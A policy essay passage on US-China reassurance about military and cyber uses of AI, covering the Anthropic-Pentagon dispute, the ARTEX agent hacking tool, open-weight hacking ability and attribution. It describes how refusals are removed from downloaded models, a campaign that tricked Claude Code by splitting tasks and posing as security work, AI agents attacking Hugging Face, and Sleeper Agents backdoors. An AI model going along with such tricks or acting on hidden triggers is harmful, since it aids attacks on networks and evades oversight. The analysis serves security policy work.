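A dispute in early 2026 tested how far the military texts could govern the use of a commercial model. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later insisted that its suppliers accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate with no human involved. Officials said they had no intention of using the models for either purpose but would not let a company set the limits.

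On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic challenged this in court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. It said the contract allowed all lawful uses but protected limits much like Anthropic's.

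The Political Declaration, which the United States had launched three years earlier, could not settle the argument because it calls for human responsibility, testing and oversight but doesn't ban weapons that operate without human involvement. The company and the government therefore argued over the wording of a contract. Chinese officials could not have learned from any public text on responsible military AI what limits applied to the models that American forces were using.

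They would have learned more from the quarrel, which showed that the American government would not give up in writing an option it said it didn't want. A signed limit would have been a modest costly signal, since the Pentagon would have given something up. Its refusal does not prove that it had secret plans, because officials also had an ordinary reason to refuse, namely to avoid a precedent in which suppliers decide how an army may use what it buys.

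But Anthropic's limits would have offered China little protection even if the Pentagon had accepted them. One concerned the surveillance of Americans, and the other would still have let an officer approve a strike on a Chinese base from a list drawn up by the model. American newspapers had already reported that the armed forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A rival also can't rely on a single company's rules, because when one supplier refused the government's terms, another was ready to supply it the same day.

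By November, Bessent was saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This is close to one of the limits Anthropic had asked for, but unlike a contract, the Shenzhen understanding cannot be enforced in court.

### Whether use is all a state can promise

Defenders of the military texts can reply that a government can credibly promise only how it will use AI. It can't say what a company's next model will be able to do, since the company may not know. It can't recall open weights or control the people who download them. But it can direct its army through a chain of command and punish officers who disobey. A promise that no drone will fire first also means the same thing however often the drone's software changes.

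This is a good argument for an incidents agreement on autonomous systems, where the other side can watch the promise being kept. It is much weaker for planning software, because outsiders can't see how an army uses such software. The American government is well placed to know whether officers read a target list before they approve it, but the Chinese government would have to take Washington's word for it.

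The word "only" is also too strong. A government can promise to pass on warnings about a company's agents, as the United States and China have begun to do with their incident channel, and it can pass laws that require companies to report. It can also write rules of conduct based on what is targeted instead of who the user is. The voluntary rules for cyberspace that UN members endorsed in 2015 are a partial precedent. Under these rules, states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.

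Two governments could promise that no AI agent run from their territory will enter the other's nuclear command networks, hospitals or power grids, whether a soldier, a spy or a company started it. They should leave out the word "knowingly", which would give each side an easy excuse, and instead promise to stop an agent within, say, six hours of a complaint. The victim could check its own network to see whether the intrusion stopped in time, without having to identify who was using the model or read any of its code.

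## Reassurance when others hold the capability

A government can keep a promise to stop an AI agent within six hours of a complaint only if someone under its authority can stop the agent. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a program that turns a typed goal into commands and lets AI agents carry out a break-in. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) summarises an FBI warning about it. The engineer had meant ARTEX for authorised security tests and took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then other people had made more than 12,000 copies.

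ARTEX has no model of its own. It works with American and Chinese models, but the FBI found that attackers who run it mostly choose those from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Neither the engineer nor DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can switch off copies on other people's computers.

Cases like this support a general argument against relying on state assurances:

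1. A government can reassure others only about what it controls.
2. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.
3. Developers publish very capable weights soon after the frontier reaches the same level.
4. So a government's assurance about a capability soon says little about the threat from it.

Suppose the United States and China had each promised in February 2026 not to use that month's best models against the other's power grid. By the summer, anyone could have downloaded a model about as good at many hacking tasks. Even if both governments had kept their word, they would still have had to defend their grids against everyone else.

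The second premise is hard to dispute, because deleting the original file leaves the copies intact. The third premise concerns timing, which researchers have measured.

### How far open models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for single models are rough. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, but its uncertainty range of 148 to 159 includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

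The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) directly tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

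AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

| Test | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | Leading models, on average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
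| AISI, hacking, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is the newest. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

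A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

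Attackers don't always need the hardest skills. In October, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A fix shows where the flaw is, and the model turned fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open equivalent would be expected between August and November. GLM-5.3, released in August, was only about level with the frontier of early 2026.

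Developers' choices have since become harder to predict. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their own models. These decisions followed an October government proposal to restrict exports of powerful models. The third premise therefore describes 2026 fairly well, but a government can make it less true by influencing developers before they publish.

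### What a downloader can change

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones with separate filters and ban users. A downloaded copy of the model comes without these protections, though it retains its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of its weights, so anyone who has the weights can change it. Developers teach refusal by training the model on examples, and anyone who downloads the model can retrain it on examples of complying. Other methods take less computation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models and found that refusal depended on one pattern in each model's internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities.

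AISI hardly needed such methods. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers simply asked again until it agreed.

A downloader can also connect the model to tools such as ARTEX or train it on documents stolen from a target. One full run in AISI's simulated network cost only roughly $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The largest open models still need expensive servers, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within about a year.

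Developers can better protect an open model by keeping material about attacks out of its training data, because people who download it then have no hidden skill to unlock. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but not perfect. A determined group could collect the missing material and train the model on it, although that takes more skill than removing the model's refusals.

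### Theft and distillation

Capability can spread even if a developer publishes nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, lists 38 distinct ways an attacker could try to steal a developer's weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

Unlike that leak, which everyone could see, a theft can go undetected. A government might tell its rivals in good faith that a company was keeping a dangerous model secure while a foreign group was already running a stolen copy. If the government later discovered the theft, warning other countries would help them protect themselves but would also reveal the security failure.

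A developer can distill a leading model without a break-in, by sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of doing this to American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. In July Bessent had claimed that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'*.

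A distilled model can learn many of the original's skills, but it doesn't come with the original's monitoring and account checks. It also can't learn skills the original never demonstrates. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at advanced hacking, which would make sense if K3 learned from models that refuse to demonstrate it. If so, a company that restricts a model's hacking skills also slows their spread through distillation. But someone who steals the model file gets everything in it, including skills the model refuses to demonstrate.

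### What investigators can see

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code. The users had divided a hacking campaign into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a security firm. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the AI did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets and that the hackers got into a few of them. Over ten days the company traced the operation, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

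Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence. It published few technical details that outsiders could use to check this claim, but it could have shown its evidence to a government in private.

If the same group had used a downloaded model, no company would have seen the instructions or been able to ban anyone, and the records would have been on the hackers' own machines. This difference comes from how people use the model, not from which company made it. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If some of those hackers used DeepSeek's own online service, the company has records of them that Beijing could demand, but it has none for those who downloaded the weights.

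Investigators can still examine the victim's network, the attackers' habits and the servers they rented. France did so after hackers turned up the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 shops and other sites in October 2026, spoiling food and starting at least 15 fires. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* says French agencies blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, citing the servers it used, similarities to its earlier attacks and traces of Farsi. Iran called the accusations baseless, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). Similar attacks hit ten other European countries in November, and The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe's freezer hacks* (2026) reports that nobody had yet assigned blame for those.

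An attacker's habits are weaker evidence of its identity when other attackers use the same tools. Freedom Bunker reports that Microsoft has linked ARTEX both to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, and to Storm-3358, which attacks banks from Cambodia for money. A victim that finds traces of ARTEX therefore can't tell from them whether the attacker was after intelligence or money.

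The attackers' choice of model is equally weak evidence of who they are. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a Chinese state group was behind a break-in, then learn that the attackers used DeepSeek. If 80% of such groups use DeepSeek and 70% of other attackers do too, the estimate rises only to 22%.

### Bessent's claim about Chinese models

On 12 November 2026 Bessent said of the French refrigerator attacks, "That was a Chinese model." *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-affiliated Global Times, quotes the remark and a Chinese professor's complaint that Bessent gave no public technical evidence. Eight days later, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, Bessent said that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models.

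The broad claim is wrong. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed breaches by theirs.

Attackers who use ARTEX favour DeepSeek partly because its cheap Flash models, according to the FBI, show no obvious guardrails when someone describes an attack as security testing. The British and American testers also found that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting.

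There is less evidence about the French attacks. News reports of the French findings mention servers, methods and language, but no AI model. The hackers may not have needed AI, since security specialists told Reuters that the attack looked easy, and the maker of many of the refrigeration units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software.

In December, the Israeli news site Ynet reported findings about the Iranian group that weaken Bessent's case a little further. Researchers at the company Recorded Future saw signs that the hackers use LiteLLM, a free tool that gives access to many models through one interface. Other researchers found possible links between the group's tools and servers running Claude, an American model. Nobody has shown that the hackers used Claude or any other model in the attacks themselves.

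Bessent may have seen secret intelligence that supports his claim. But even if an Iranian unit did use a Chinese model, that would show only that Iran could get the model, as anyone can, not that China had helped.

### What a government can still offer

If 1,000 groups can run a model, one government's promise not to attack with it rules out only one of them, so the promise does little to reduce the total threat. But a government under attack also needs to know whether a rival state was responsible. Open weights make a rival's assurance that it was not responsible more valuable, because there are so many other suspects.

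A state can notify other countries before a company in its territory publishes a model's weights. A private company has set a precedent for this kind of notice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The company used the time to strengthen its safeguards, and it alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before the release. A government could pass such warnings to other countries.

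A government can warn others about a release only if it knows about the release itself. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies and immediately required companies to register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model. If publishing weights counts, Beijing will have the information it needs to warn others. The American government may not have it, because the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

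States can also share warnings about groups and tools. The FBI published its ARTEX warning, so Chinese officials could read it, but a private message could have reached them earlier and listed the attackers' servers. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that in May 2026 Bessent announced a joint protocol on keeping criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models. Warnings about groups that threaten both countries would fit naturally into that protocol.

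Help in tracing an attack can be worth more than a warning. If hackers attack a French supermarket chain through rented servers in Malaysia, only the hosting firm may know who paid for them. Such firms often delete their logs within weeks, while formal requests for legal assistance can take months. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, lets one member ask another to have data preserved quickly and sets up round-the-clock contacts for this. China signed it at the opening ceremony in October 2025, but the United States did not.

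A state accused of an attack can best support its denial by helping to find those responsible. It can't show that none of its agencies ran a downloaded model, because no complete record of users exists, but it can show who did run it. In January 2022, Russia's security service said it had arrested 14 suspected members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. American officials welcomed the arrests, but the cooperation collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. The arrests were stronger evidence than a denial alone would have been, though they also suggested that Russia could have acted sooner.

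### A duty to act

Under international law, a state can be held responsible for harm it did not order. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania watched the channel closely, must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The Court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

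Lawyers call the resulting duty due diligence, and governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands say it does. The United States, Britain and Israel have argued that states have not yet accepted it as law there. The UN's voluntary cyber rules of 2015 contain a similar promise. UN experts explained in 2021 that a state that learns of an attack from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it, but is not obliged to monitor everything on its networks.

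This standard suits confidence-building because once a victim such as France has sent the host government a list of servers, that government can't say it didn't know. But the duty falls on the country the attack comes from. If Storm-3358 runs a Chinese model in Cambodia, the Cambodian government has to act, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing won't help unless it includes countries like Cambodia.

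UN Security Council Resolution 1540 applies before anyone has attacked. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the network that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had used to sell nuclear technology. It binds every UN member. States must not help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, must outlaw such efforts, and must control related materials through security measures, border checks and export rules. They report their laws to a Council committee that has no inspectors.

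UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already covers a terrorist who uses a downloaded AI model to help make a biological weapon, because it requires states to outlaw the attempt whatever tools he uses. It doesn't cover hacking. The Council could adopt a similar resolution on AI, but any of its five permanent members could veto it, and the United States has opposed much milder UN texts on military AI.

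A state could follow the same approach in its own law. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that China's draft export controls cover model weights above certain performance thresholds, and that the commerce ministry cited possible attacks by non-state actors on infrastructure and government systems. If the controls lost Chinese companies customers, they would be a fairly believable sign of concern about such attacks. But Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hackers in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. That would give it a reason to keep the best models at home even if it didn't care about foreign victims.

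The draft excludes open-source technology that is already public, presumably because export controls can't bring it back. Customs officers could seize Khan's centrifuges at a port, but they can't do that with a published model, so 1540-style controls would mostly help with models that haven't been published yet.

### Open weights as evidence

Some people see open weights as reassuring because a rival can download the model and test it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release and concluded that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

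Publishing a model's weights solves several problems that make exchanged test results hard to trust. CAISI could choose its own secret tasks, software and computing budget, and Z.ai could not substitute a weaker model. Chinese officials have no comparable way to examine GPT-6 Astra. ChinaTalk argues that publishing weights and designs has won Chinese companies trust abroad.

Openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

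Published weights are limited evidence of a rival state's capabilities because they show only what its companies chose to publish. The launch of Qwen without its weights shows that a company may keep its best model to itself, and an army could have an improved version of any open model. Inspecting the weights doesn't reveal who uses them and may not reveal how the model will behave. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

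Publication therefore at least slightly eases the fear that a rival has a decisive secret lead, but it increases the danger of misuse by everyone else. For a model that could help somebody attack a hospital, admitting foreign testers is better than publishing, because they can examine the model without the whole world receiving it. A developer could admit them during a delay like Z.ai's, though that delay of two weeks may be too short if an assessment takes three. If it later published the weights, the testers could compare hashes to confirm that the public file was the one they had examined.
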